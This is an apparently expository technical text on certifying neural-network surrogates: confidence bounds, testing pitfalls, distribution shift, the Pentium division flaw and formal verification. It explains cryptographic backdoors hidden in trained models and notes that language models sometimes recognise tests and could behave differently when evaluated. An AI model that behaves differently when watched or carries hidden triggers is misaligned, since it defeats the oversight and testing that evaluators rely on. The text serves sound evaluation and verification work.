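The binomial calculation is no longer valid if the tester chooses the tolerance after looking at the errors. If a surrogate's errors are mostly below 0.012, a tolerance of 0.012 will look better than one of 0.01, and a slightly different sample might have favored 0.011. The bound at each single tolerance is wrong at most 5 percent of the time, but the chance that it is wrong at *some* tolerance is higher, and a tester who searches for the most flattering tolerance tends to find one where it is wrong.

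The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality repairs this. Write Ĉ(τ) for the empirical coverage and C(τ) for the true coverage. For n independent draws,

P[the largest gap between Ĉ(τ) and C(τ) over all τ exceeds ξ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nξ²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives ξ = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 0.043 for n = 1,000. With 95 percent confidence, the whole curve of true coverage lies within 4.3 percentage points of the measured curve, so the tester may choose any tolerance after seeing the results. Narrowing the margin to one point takes about 18,400 draws.

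Only overstatement matters for a minimum-coverage claim, so a one-sided version of the inequality is enough. This version drops the factor of 2, and its width at n = 1,000 is 0.039. Pascal Massart proved it in 1990 with a mild restriction on the failure probability, and Reeve (2024) removed the restriction in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*.

The band is loose near full coverage. If all 1,000 errors are below some tolerance, the band supports a coverage of 96.1 percent at that tolerance, compared with 99.7 percent for a tolerance fixed beforehand. Reeve also proves a version that narrows where the true coverage is close to 0 or 100 percent, but the bound has an extra logarithmic factor.

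A short list of tolerances is often a better choice. A tester who names ten in advance can calculate each bound at 99.5 percent confidence, which keeps the chance of any bound being wrong to at most 5 percent. Dividing the allowed error among several claims like this is called the *Bonferroni correction*. If all 1,000 tests pass at a listed tolerance, the supported coverage there is 99.5 percent.

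### Stopping early and picking winners

Suppose a surrogate has a true coverage of 94 percent, and a tester needs 59 straight passes to claim 95 percent. One attempt succeeds with a probability of 2.6 percent. If the tester discards the sample after each failure and starts again, the chance of success within ten attempts is 23 percent, and success is eventually certain if the tester keeps going. Nothing in the final sample shows that earlier ones were discarded.

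Few testers do this so openly. More often, they check the results every hundred tests and stop once the bound reaches the target, which also gives the surrogate several chances to pass. To avoid this, the tester can fix n in advance or use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with the stated confidence applying to all of them at once. A confidence sequence lets the tester check at any time and stop for any reason.

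Choosing among surrogates weakens the guarantee in a similar way. If a researcher tests 20 surrogates on separate samples and each bound has a 5 percent chance of being too high, the chance that at least one is too high is 64 percent. The surrogate with the best bound is more likely than the others to have one that is too high. The Bonferroni correction allows each bound a 0.25 percent chance of error, so supporting 95 percent coverage takes 117 tests per surrogate without a failure, instead of 59. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the best surrogate using the first samples and then run 59 new tests on it. The new tests played no part in the choice, so the ordinary bound is valid for them.

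*evalci* offers two corrections for model comparisons that are less strict than Bonferroni's. Holm's procedure also limits the chance of any false finding, but it rejects null hypotheses more readily. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The library applies either one to every comparison a user runs, including those left out of the paper.

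The same caution applies within one surrogate's results. Block 5's coverage of 0.972 on its best stress prompt is correct for that prompt, but it would be a misleading estimate for the next prompt.

### Why the mean error has no such bound

Coverage is an average of zeros and ones, so a rare input can't change it much. A rare input can change the mean error by any amount, because a single error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a surrogate is exact except on one input in 100,000, where its error is E. A random sample of 1,000 inputs misses that input 99 percent of the time, and every measured error is then zero. The mean error is E/100,000, which is 1 if E is 100,000 and a million if E is 10¹¹. An upper confidence bound computed from the all-zero sample would have to hold for every value of E, so no finite bound is valid.

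Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem in this form: if a method's interval contains the true mean at least 95 percent of the time for every distribution with a finite mean, then for each such distribution and each number, the interval contains that number at least 95 percent of the time. The proof mixes a distribution with a tiny probability of an enormous value, which can change the mean by any amount while hardly changing the samples.

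Knowing that errors can't be negative isn't enough to give a useful upper confidence bound on their mean, as Chen (2023) sets out to show in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. It does give a lower bound. A non-negative quantity exceeds 20 times its mean at most 5 percent of the time, so a single observed error divided by 20 is a valid but weak 95 percent lower confidence bound. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests for non-negative data with no cap on the values and possibly infinite variance. Tests can therefore show that a surrogate's mean error is large, but they can't show that it is small without a further assumption.

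One such assumption is a known cap on the error. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, construct intervals for the mean of values between 0 and 1 that are valid for every distribution and sample size, and nearly as narrow as possible for large samples. In the 65,536-input example, suppose the tester knows that no error exceeds 1,000. After 1,000 perfect tests, at most 0.3 percent of inputs have any error, so the mean error is at most about 3, compared with a true mean of 0.015.

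The cap on the error has to come from somewhere other than the sample, so the observed maximum can't serve as the cap. Such a cap is a global error bound, which is a stronger claim than the bound on the mean that the tester wants to derive from it. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) uses a weaker assumption, a known limit on the variance or a similar measure of spread, and notes that some such limit is unavoidable. A tester can also clip every error at a chosen value and compute a confidence bound on the mean of the clipped errors. However, that mean leaves out the amount by which rare errors exceed the chosen value, which is what makes them dangerous.

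So extra prompts alone, however many, would not give an upper confidence bound for BlockCert's mean errors, such as 0.0238 for block 15.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) combines several of these repairs for the intervention experiments that test explanations of networks. Researchers usually run a few thousand such interventions and report one average, often after watching the results come in and adjusting the tests.

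The method begins with the *estimand*, the quantity to be estimated. The researcher declares a distribution D over inputs, a distribution Π over interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. The estimand is the average score when inputs come from D and interventions from Π. For a surrogate, the score Z measures disagreement with the original after matching interventions, and the *fidelity* is

F = 1 − E[Z]

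If Z is 1 when the two predictions differ and 0 when they agree, F is the interchange intervention accuracy described earlier. This accuracy is a coverage figure over pairs of an input and an intervention.

For a sample size fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the measured one, with confidence 1 − δ. At 95 percent confidence and n = 1,000, the margin is 0.043. Asiaee turns this into a confidence sequence by spreading the allowed error δ over all sample sizes. Sample size n receives a share δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The margin becomes

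bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

which is 0.095 at n = 1,000. Permission to check after every test has more than doubled it.

The Hoeffding margin depends only on n, even when nearly all the scores are the same. A *betting* confidence sequence takes advantage of such low variation. For each candidate value m of the average, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. After n scores the gambler has

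Kₙ(m) = Π (1 + λₜ(Bₜ − m))

where Bₜ is the score at step t and λₜ is the size and direction of the bet, which may depend only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 percent. The method therefore discards any m for which it does. The remaining values form the interval, and they remain valid however often the researcher looks.

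Asiaee compared the two sequences on a small network that classifies handwritten digits with over 98 percent accuracy. Four methods reduced its second hidden layer from 512 units to between 32 and 384. One of them, *soft intervention*, replaces the removed units with learned combinations of the remaining ones. Each test took two images and replaced the values of randomly selected retained units on one image with their values on the other, in both the original and the reduced network.

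The soft-intervention surrogate had an estimated fidelity of 0.984 with 256 units kept and a 10 percent chance of swapping each. Certifying a fidelity of at least 0.95 took 342 tests with betting and 9,849 with Hoeffding. For a threshold of 0.90, the counts were 93 and 1,219.

The Hoeffding bound requires many tests however good the surrogate is. When the "reduced" network kept all 512 units, and so was identical to the original, certifying 0.95 took 4,172 tests with Hoeffding and 125 with betting. The exact binomial bound needs 59 if the tester fixes the number beforehand, so with a perfect surrogate, being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of tests.

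The choice of confidence sequence can also determine whether a comparison shows which method is better. A paired test compared soft intervention with removing units at random, using the same images and swaps, and estimated a difference of 0.033. The Hoeffding sequence gave a margin of 0.067, too wide to rank the two methods, but the betting sequence gave a margin of 0.016, which was narrow enough.

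A researcher who finds a failure often wants to try more tests like it, but a plain average of those tests would overstate the failure rate because it gives too much weight to difficult cases. Asiaee corrects this with *importance weighting*. At each step, the method draws a test from a mixture of the declared distribution Π and an auxiliary distribution aimed at likely failures, in proportions 1 − α and α. It then multiplies each score by Π(I)/q(I), the probability of intervention I under Π divided by its probability under the mixture. An intervention five times as likely under the mixture as under Π therefore counts one fifth as much. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), or 1.43 when α is 0.3, so the weighted scores stay bounded, as the confidence sequences require.

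The weighting kept the estimates accurate but didn't reduce the number of tests needed. For one surrogate whose fidelity was near the threshold, ordinary random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests to certify 0.90, while sampling that kept adjusting toward past failures took 3,800. Even when the task was to show that a poor surrogate's fidelity was below 0.70, random sampling had the lowest median, 88 tests against 118, over five runs each. In practice, the weighting lets a researcher search for failures and still report an accurate average.

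The second set of experiments examined how much a few attention heads contribute to GPT-2 small's behavior on the recipient-naming task described earlier. Asiaee ran the model on corrupted prompts, restored the chosen heads' values from the clean prompts, and measured the share of the clean behavior this recovered, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The table gives the number of tests, out of a budget of 2,000, needed to certify an average recovery.

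| Heads in the circuit | Estimated recovery | Tests for 0.90, Hoeffding | Tests for 0.90, betting | Tests for 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | not certified | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | not certified | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

Hoeffding's bound certified none of the circuits at 0.95. At 2,000 tests its margin was about 0.070, compared with about 0.005 for the betting bound. Three heads recover nearly as much as 13, so the heads added later contribute little to this score. The certificates apply to mean recovery, and a mean of 0.97 is compatible with the circuit recovering nothing on a small share of prompts.

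To test whether the guarantee holds when results are checked repeatedly during testing, Asiaee ran 500 simulated evaluations, checked the interval after every ten tests, and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen beforehand. The 95 percent betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6 percent of runs, and the Hoeffding intervals contained it in every run. To compare several components or circuits, the method uses the Bonferroni correction.

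The certificate is statistical and covers only the declared score. It doesn't establish whether an explanation has found the right mechanism, so a flexible alignment map that reaches 100 percent accuracy on an untrained network would still receive an excellent certificate.

It also covers only the declared interventions. In the digit experiments, raising the swap probability from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the number of values exchanged at a time from about 26 to about 128 of the 256 retained. The estimated fidelity of the soft-intervention surrogate fell from 0.984 to 0.559, and no reduced network in the main comparison could be certified at 0.90. The choice of score also began to matter. In a separate comparison, three measures of disagreement gave overlapping intervals up to a swap probability of 0.2. At 0.5, counting changed predictions gave a fidelity of 0.674, while a clipped measure of the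 difference between the predicted probabilities gave 0.578, with intervals that did not overlap.

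## When the tested inputs are not the ones that matter

When Asiaee swapped more values at a time, one surrogate's estimated fidelity fell sharply, although neither the surrogate nor the original had changed. A confidence bound on coverage likewise holds only for the distribution the test inputs were sampled from, and the people who rely on it usually face inputs from a different one. Applying the bound in deployment requires a limit on how far the two distributions differ.

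### The B-fold rule

Let D be the distribution of inputs in testing and D′ the distribution in deployment. Let U be the set of uncovered inputs, those whose error exceeds the tolerance. Suppose that no input is more than B times as likely in deployment as in testing, so that D′(x) ≤ B · D(x) for every x. Adding up over the inputs in U gives

D′(U) = Σ D′(x) ≤ B · Σ D(x) = B · D(U)

The failure rate therefore grows by at most a factor of B, so a coverage of at least c in testing implies a coverage of at least 1 − B(1 − c) in deployment.

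In the earlier example of the German speech recogniser, the share of male speakers rose from 50 to 80 percent, so B is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, if nothing else about the speakers changes. The surrogate failed on 5.5 percent of voices under the planned mix, so by the rule it fails on at most 8.8 percent under the actual mix. It actually failed on 2.8 percent because it did better on male voices, but the bound must also hold when a surrogate does worse on the group whose share grows.

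The rule's bound is sometimes exact. Suppose one of 65,536 equally likely test inputs fails, and a system sends that input half the time. The input is then 32,768 times as likely as in testing, so the rule allows a failure rate of up to 32,768/65,536, or 50 percent, which is the actual rate.

Suppose no input is more than B times as likely in deployment as in testing. The true failure rate in deployment is then at most B times the true rate on the test distribution. If a system passes all of 1,000 tests, the rate on the test distribution is at most 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The limit in deployment is then 3 percent if B is 10, and 100 percent if B is above about 330. If deployment can send inputs that testing never produces, no finite B exists, and the test results don't limit the failure rate in deployment unless something else limits how often those inputs occur.

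Overall similarity between the two distributions is a weak substitute for B. Suppose 99 percent of deployment inputs follow the testing distribution and 1 percent are of a new kind. The failure rate can then rise by up to one percentage point. That matters little if the rate was 5 percent, but it is a ten-thousandfold increase if the rate was one in a million. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove a related result about the highest risk scores a model will produce. Two distributions can be extremely close in KL divergence and Wasserstein distance and still differ by any amount in those top scores once the deployment is large enough.

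B depends on every input, including those nobody has seen, so comparing samples from the two distributions can't establish it. A tester can instead design the test to limit B. If a tenth of the tests are drawn at random from a log of real requests and the rest from a collection of difficult cases, B is at most 10 for any deployment that follows the log's distribution. Asiaee's importance weighting relies on the same fact.

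### The Pentium division flaw

In 1994, Intel and IBM published very different estimates of how often Intel's faulty Pentium processor would give a wrong answer. The processor divided numbers in steps, as in long division. At each step it looked up the next digit of the quotient, a whole number from −2 to 2, in a table indexed by the leading bits of the divisor and the remainder. Five entries that should have held 2 held 0. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study that read the table from the chip under a microscope, counts 16 missing entries, 11 of which have no effect.

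A division can reach one of the five harmful entries only if the divisor's binary digits start in one of five ways and continue with a run of ones. Such divisors lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or just below one of these numbers multiplied by a power of two.

Intel presented its estimate in a white paper by Sharangpani and Barton (1994), *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*. It assumed that every 64-bit pattern was equally likely for both numbers in a division. The fraction of failing pairs is then 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 9 billion. Intel calculated that an average spreadsheet user, doing 1,000 divisions a day, would see an error once in 27,000 years. At that rate, 9 billion divisions take 9 million days, or about 24,600 years, so the published time is about a tenth too long.

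IBM (1994) published a study on December 12, the day it announced it was stopping shipments of Pentium computers. It argued that spreadsheet users don't divide random bit patterns. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so 4.1 − 1.1 gives a number slightly below 3, which is a dangerous divisor. IBM added and subtracted ten random prices at a time and counted how many results were dangerous. It found 188 in 100,000 for prices with one digit before the decimal point and 45 in 100,000 for prices with two. The study's summary gives the first rate as one in 300, but 188 in 100,000 is about one in 530.

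IBM assumed in its estimate that one divisor in 1,000 is dangerous. For random bit patterns, it put the probability of a dangerous divisor at about one in 13 billion, so B between the two distributions is at least 13 million. IBM also assumed that a dangerous divisor triggers the error for one numerator in 100,000. Together, the two assumptions give one wrong division in 100 million.

IBM also assumed far more divisions. It estimated that a spreadsheet performs about 4,700 divisions a second while recalculating, and that a typical user spends 15 minutes a day recalculating. That user would perform 4.2 million divisions a day and encounter one error every 24 days.

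Intel's estimate of 9 million days is about 380,000 times IBM's 24. The choice of numbers to divide accounts for a factor of 90 and the number of divisions per day for the other 4,200, so most of the disagreement was about how much people divide. Gwennap's article *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (December 26, 1994) disputed IBM's count of divisions. A recalculation mostly repeats earlier divisions, and repeating one that came out right can't produce a new error. If only one division in 100 were new, IBM's 24 days would become about six and a half years. Gwennap also considered IBM's rate of one error in 100 million divisions an extreme upper limit, because it ignored how often people divide by whole numbers, which can't trigger the flaw.

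The error rate can be much higher than IBM's for other inputs. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (1995) tested "bruised" integers, which are whole numbers below 100 reduced by one millionth. The table compares four kinds of input on the same chip.

| Numbers divided | Error rate | Compared with random bit patterns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bit patterns | 1 in 9 billion | 1 | Sharangpani and Barton |
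| Divisors from simple decimal arithmetic | 1 in 100 million | 90 times | IBM |
| Divisors just below a whole number, such as 2.9999995 | 1 in 200,000 | 45,000 times | Tim Coe, in Gwennap |
| Bruised integers below 100 | 1 in 400, counting only relative errors of at least one in a million | about 22 million times | Pratt |

Intel's figure was correct for random bit patterns, and according to Gwennap, more than a trillion test cases were consistent with it. More random tests would have made the figure more precise but no closer to the error rate for prices.

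Deliberately chosen tests can have the same weakness. Pratt points out that testers who believe certain table entries are unreachable will not write tests that reach them. The Pentium also had a built-in circuit that checked its lookup table against the intended values, but those values were wrong.

A worst-case bound avoids the argument about which numbers people divide. Edelman (1997) proves that the Pentium's largest absolute error in dividing numbers between 1 and 2 is on the order of 10⁻⁵, but also warns that evaluating the risk to Pentium users may be infeasible.

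### Rare failures at scale

Even if test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, deployment usually involves far more of them. A failure rate of one in a million produces an average of a thousand failures in a billion uses.

If coverage at tolerance τ is c, the chance that n independent inputs all stay within τ is cⁿ. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this formula to calculate the chance that at least one of n queries carries a high risk of a harmful output. At 99.9999 percent coverage, a million inputs all stay within tolerance about 37 percent of the time, and a billion practically never do. By the zero-failure bound, a tester needs about 3 million passes without a failure to support a failure rate of at most one in a million, and about 3 billion for one in a billion.

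Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from samples too small to contain any. For each test query, they measure the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. A query that gets a safe answer may still have a p of one in 10,000, so p gives more information than a pass or fail. They convert it to a score

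ψ = −log(−log p)

and write S(ψ) for the fraction of queries that score above ψ. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, log S(ψ) is roughly a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the point where S = 1/n. This gives the score that one query in n should exceed, which is their forecast for the worst of n queries.

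The queries in the misuse experiments asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

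These results assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that adversaries don't adapt to the model. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, so going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would mean extrapolating much further, by a factor of a million.

A later test by Schwarzer and Niekum was less favorable. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and a risk score based on the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts. All the prompts came from one dataset, so the eleven results are not independent.

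Schwarzer and Niekum explain how such errors arise. If a kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in deployment, the line describes only the other prompts. The forecast is also too low if the scores rise faster than a straight line. Random variation usually makes this forecast too high, so it is unlikely to explain why all eleven were too low. To correct the errors, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model itself until its highest scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2.

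A surrogate's error e(x) is already a continuous score, so a tester could extrapolate its largest values in the same way. The estimate would depend on the shape of the tail and would lack the guarantee that a confidence bound or a proof gives.

### When someone chooses the inputs

Someone who wants the surrogate to fail can choose its inputs instead of drawing them at random. If they know one failing input, they can send it every time, and coverage on the inputs they send is then zero, whether the uncovered fraction is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. The Pentium flaw became easy to trigger once people had published an example. Anyone with a flawed chip could type (4195835 / 3145727) × 3145727 into a spreadsheet and get 4195579, which is too low by 256.

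An adversary may also want to alter a particular input slightly instead of sending an arbitrary one. Keeping the uncovered set small offers little protection against this, because in high dimensions even a small set can be close to almost every input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites the general result that a random point in d dimensions very likely lies within a distance of order √d of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier.

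Suppose that one in a million 10,000-bit strings is uncovered. Whichever strings those are, at least 99 percent of all strings can be turned into an uncovered one by changing at most 415 bits, about 4 percent of the length. If uncovered strings are a thousand times rarer, the number rises only to 474. These bounds follow from a standard inequality for functions that change by at most one when a single bit changes. The inequality guarantees that such changes exist but gives no method for finding them.

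For an adversary, the difficulty of finding a failing input matters more than the size of the uncovered set. A search and a random sample measure different things. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that a search for extreme failures shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely failure is under a stated distribution of prompts.

### Failures that no feasible test can find

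Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who trains a model can make its failures practically impossible for others to find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly adds a *backdoor*, a mechanism that lets the company change the decision on any application by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The bank could test the classifier on any feasible number of ordinary applications without detecting the backdoor.

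One construction modifies a classifier using a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The modified classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Without the key, a tester limited to a feasible amount of computation can't find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. This theorem applies to every training procedure and assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

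Suppose the honest classifier is the original and the modified one is the surrogate, with an error of 1 whenever their answers differ. Inputs with valid signatures are so rare that every random sample of feasible size would show 100 percent coverage, and the confidence bound on true coverage would be correct. The true worst error would still be 1, and the key holder could produce it whenever they chose.

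This construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who reads the classifier's code. A second theorem covers testers who can see every weight, but it applies only to networks that have one hidden layer of random weights and whose training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker replaces the random weights with others that look random but contain a secret pattern, and adding the key to any input then reverses the classification. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, which is similar to the assumptions behind modern cryptography. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can work out the key.

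The theorems concern deliberate tampering and don't imply that ordinary training produces such failures. Later work extends the attack to a wider class of networks and to language models by using *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program without changing what it computes. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes these constructions as far from practical.

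The attacker's means of access also matter. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can learn the secret trigger rule from those labels, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the harder problem. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor they can't find.

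### Models that recognize tests

A model can also behave differently in tests even if no one planted a backdoor. AI developers and outside evaluators have reported that recent language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently, but it could.

If the model's behavior depends on features that appear in test prompts but not in real requests, the test distribution assigns zero probability to the inputs that matter. No finite B exists, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Drawing the tests from real requests removes the features that distinguish tests from real use, provided the surrounding setup also looks the same.

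A surrogate fitted only to recordings from tests, such as a short program, could match all of them and still describe behavior that the model doesn't show in use. An exact copy of the model's weights, like those in BlockCert, would reproduce any change in behavior between tests and use.

### When typical-case accuracy is enough

Many uses don't need a guarantee for every input. Gwennap concluded that the Pentium flaw was harmless for most people. More than 80 percent of the errors affected only digits beyond the sixth, where a spreadsheet user was unlikely to notice them. The processor itself was expected to last about 200 years, far less than the 27,000 years Intel estimated between division errors, and an ordinary Windows program probably failed every few days.

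This reasoning holds when the inputs in use resemble the tested ones closely enough to give a small B, and when nobody gains by making the surrogate fail. The total harm from failures must also be acceptable. On average, it equals the number of uses times the failure rate times the average harm per failure. Coverage limits only the failure rate, so the harm from a single failure needs its own limit, just as a bound on the mean error needs a cap on the size of the error.

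It also matters whether users can detect an error. A crash is obvious, but the faulty Pentium gave no sign that a result was wrong. Gwennap advised engineers to get a corrected chip for future work and told mathematicians to treat any such calculations they had already done on a Pentium as suspect. Thomas Nicely, the professor who made the flaw public, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. One wrong reciprocal makes such a sum wrong, however accurate the other divisions are.

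The same distinction applies to a program that imitates an attention head. If the program matches the head on 95 percent of simple stories, a researcher can use it to learn what the head usually does on such stories. But that figure can't prove that the head never draws on a certain kind of token, because a single exception among the other 5 percent would make the claim false.

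## How a bound for every input is proved

To prove that a program for an attention head has no exceptions, or that a surrogate's error never exceeds ε, a researcher must account for every input in the domain. If the domain is small, a computer can run them all. Otherwise, a verifier can find the worst input by exact optimization, or it can calculate limits on the values in each layer, up to the output. If those limits are too wide, the verifier splits the domain into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each.

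### Running every input

Exhaustive testing requires no theory of the network, and it tests the program itself rather than a mathematical description of it. The number of inputs to test doubles with every extra bit. Gladman and colleagues could check every single-precision value, but a function of two single-precision numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs.

The number of possible inputs grows even faster for text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound method that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try a number of inputs proportional to the size of the domain, because the last untried input could be the faulty one, as in the example of one fault among 65,536 inputs. A verifier can avoid this only by using the network's weights or by restricting the claim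 to a domain with a simple structure.

### Joining the original and the surrogate

Most verifiers bound the output of a single function, while a claim about error involves two. The usual solution is to build one network that contains both the original f and the surrogate g, gives them the same input, and subtracts the results:

h(x) = f(x) − g(x)

The *difference network* h computes f − g. If f and g each have m outputs, the L∞ error is at most ε exactly when every output of h lies between −ε and ε, so the verifier has 2m inequalities to prove. The subtraction itself loses no precision. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe a tool that checks whether one output is at most another by adding a final layer that computes their difference. That layer is linear, so the tool handles it exactly.

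Other norms need an extra step. If each of 768 outputs is within ε, the Euclidean error can be as large as √768 · ε, or about 28ε. The alternative is to compute the norm inside the network by squaring the differences and summing them. The verifier α,β-CROWN supports both operations, according to its 2026 tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

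*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes problems of this kind from a yearly competition. In the LinearizeNN problems, the original is a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the surrogate is a set of linear formulas, each for its own region of inputs. The verifier has to prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula throughout the region. The competition's file format could not express a limit on the output that depends on the input, so the designers added a connection that carries the inputs past the network to its end, and a layer there that computes the linear formula. In 2026 the competition introduced a new version of the format, in which one specification can name several networks.

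The verifier has to use the fact that f and g receive the same x. If it bounded them separately, and both ranged from 0 to 10 over the domain, it could only prove that the error is at most 10, even if the two functions were identical.

### Exact solving

Many of the networks that verifiers handle use the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

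ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

Between the ReLUs, these networks only multiply by fixed weights and add, so the ReLUs are the only obstacle to treating the whole network as a system of linear equations. Suppose the verifier has already established that the input z of one ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The output y then satisfies four linear conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l(1 − s)

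The variable s must be 0 or 1. If s is 1, the conditions force y to equal z, and if s is 0, they force y to be zero. Finding the largest output of the difference network is then a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimization problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Apart from numerical error in the solver, solving it gives the true worst error ε* and an input that produces it.

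A network with n undecided ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ settings of the switches. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly, but Bosman, Berger and colleagues note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that commercial solvers finish many instances in reasonable time. A ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative needs no switch. Tight limits l and u make the problem much easier by showing which ReLUs these are, and exact solvers usually calculate the limits first.

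A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always settles whether a bound holds. Bosman and colleagues used complete verifiers to estimate how much change each image could withstand before a classifier might mislabel it. This worked for small networks that read handwritten digits. For convolutional networks that classify small color photographs or traffic signs, complete verification took too much computation to give dependable results. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete. An incomplete verifier can fail to prove a true claim.

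### Passing limits from layer to layer

Incomplete verifiers work by *bound propagation*. They start from the range of the inputs and calculate a range that must contain the values in each layer. A function with one input shows how much the result depends on the way they do this. On the interval from 0 to 1, let the original be

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x)

and let the surrogate be the constant 1. Both x and 1 − x are at least zero on this interval, so f(x) = x + (1 − x) = 1, and the true error is zero everywhere.

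*Interval arithmetic* replaces each number with a range. Here x lies in [0, 1], and so does 1 − x. The ReLUs leave these ranges unchanged, their sum lies in [0, 2], and subtracting the surrogate gives [−1, 1], which proves that the error is at most 1. This bound is valid but far too large, because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and so allows x = 1 in the first and x = 0 in the second.

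Splitting the interval into k equal pieces limits this mistake. On the piece from i/k to (i + 1)/k, the first term lies in that range and the second lies between 1 − (i + 1)/k and 1 − i/k, so their sum is between 1 − 1/k and 1 + 1/k. The error is therefore at most 1/k. An error bound of 0.01 requires 100 pieces, and no finite number of pieces proves that the error is zero.

A *linear relaxation* keeps x as a symbol instead of turning it into a range. Since neither ReLU receives a negative number on this interval, the verifier can replace them with x and 1 − x. The difference is then x + (1 − x) − 1 = 0, so a single pass without splitting proves the exact answer.

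Another way to keep track of the shared input is to use a *zonotope*, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as the set of points reachable from a center by moving along fixed directions, each by an amount between −1 and 1. With t as that amount, x is 0.5 + 0.5t and 1 − x is 0.5 − 0.5t. The t terms cancel in the sum, so the error is again zero.

### When a ReLU can switch

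The relaxation was exact in this example because neither ReLU changed its behavior within the interval. If the input z of a ReLU can be negative or positive, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. Li and colleagues give them as

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier then works backward from the output, replacing each ReLU with whichever line gives a valid bound, until only the network's inputs remain. The largest value of a linear expression over a box is easy to calculate.

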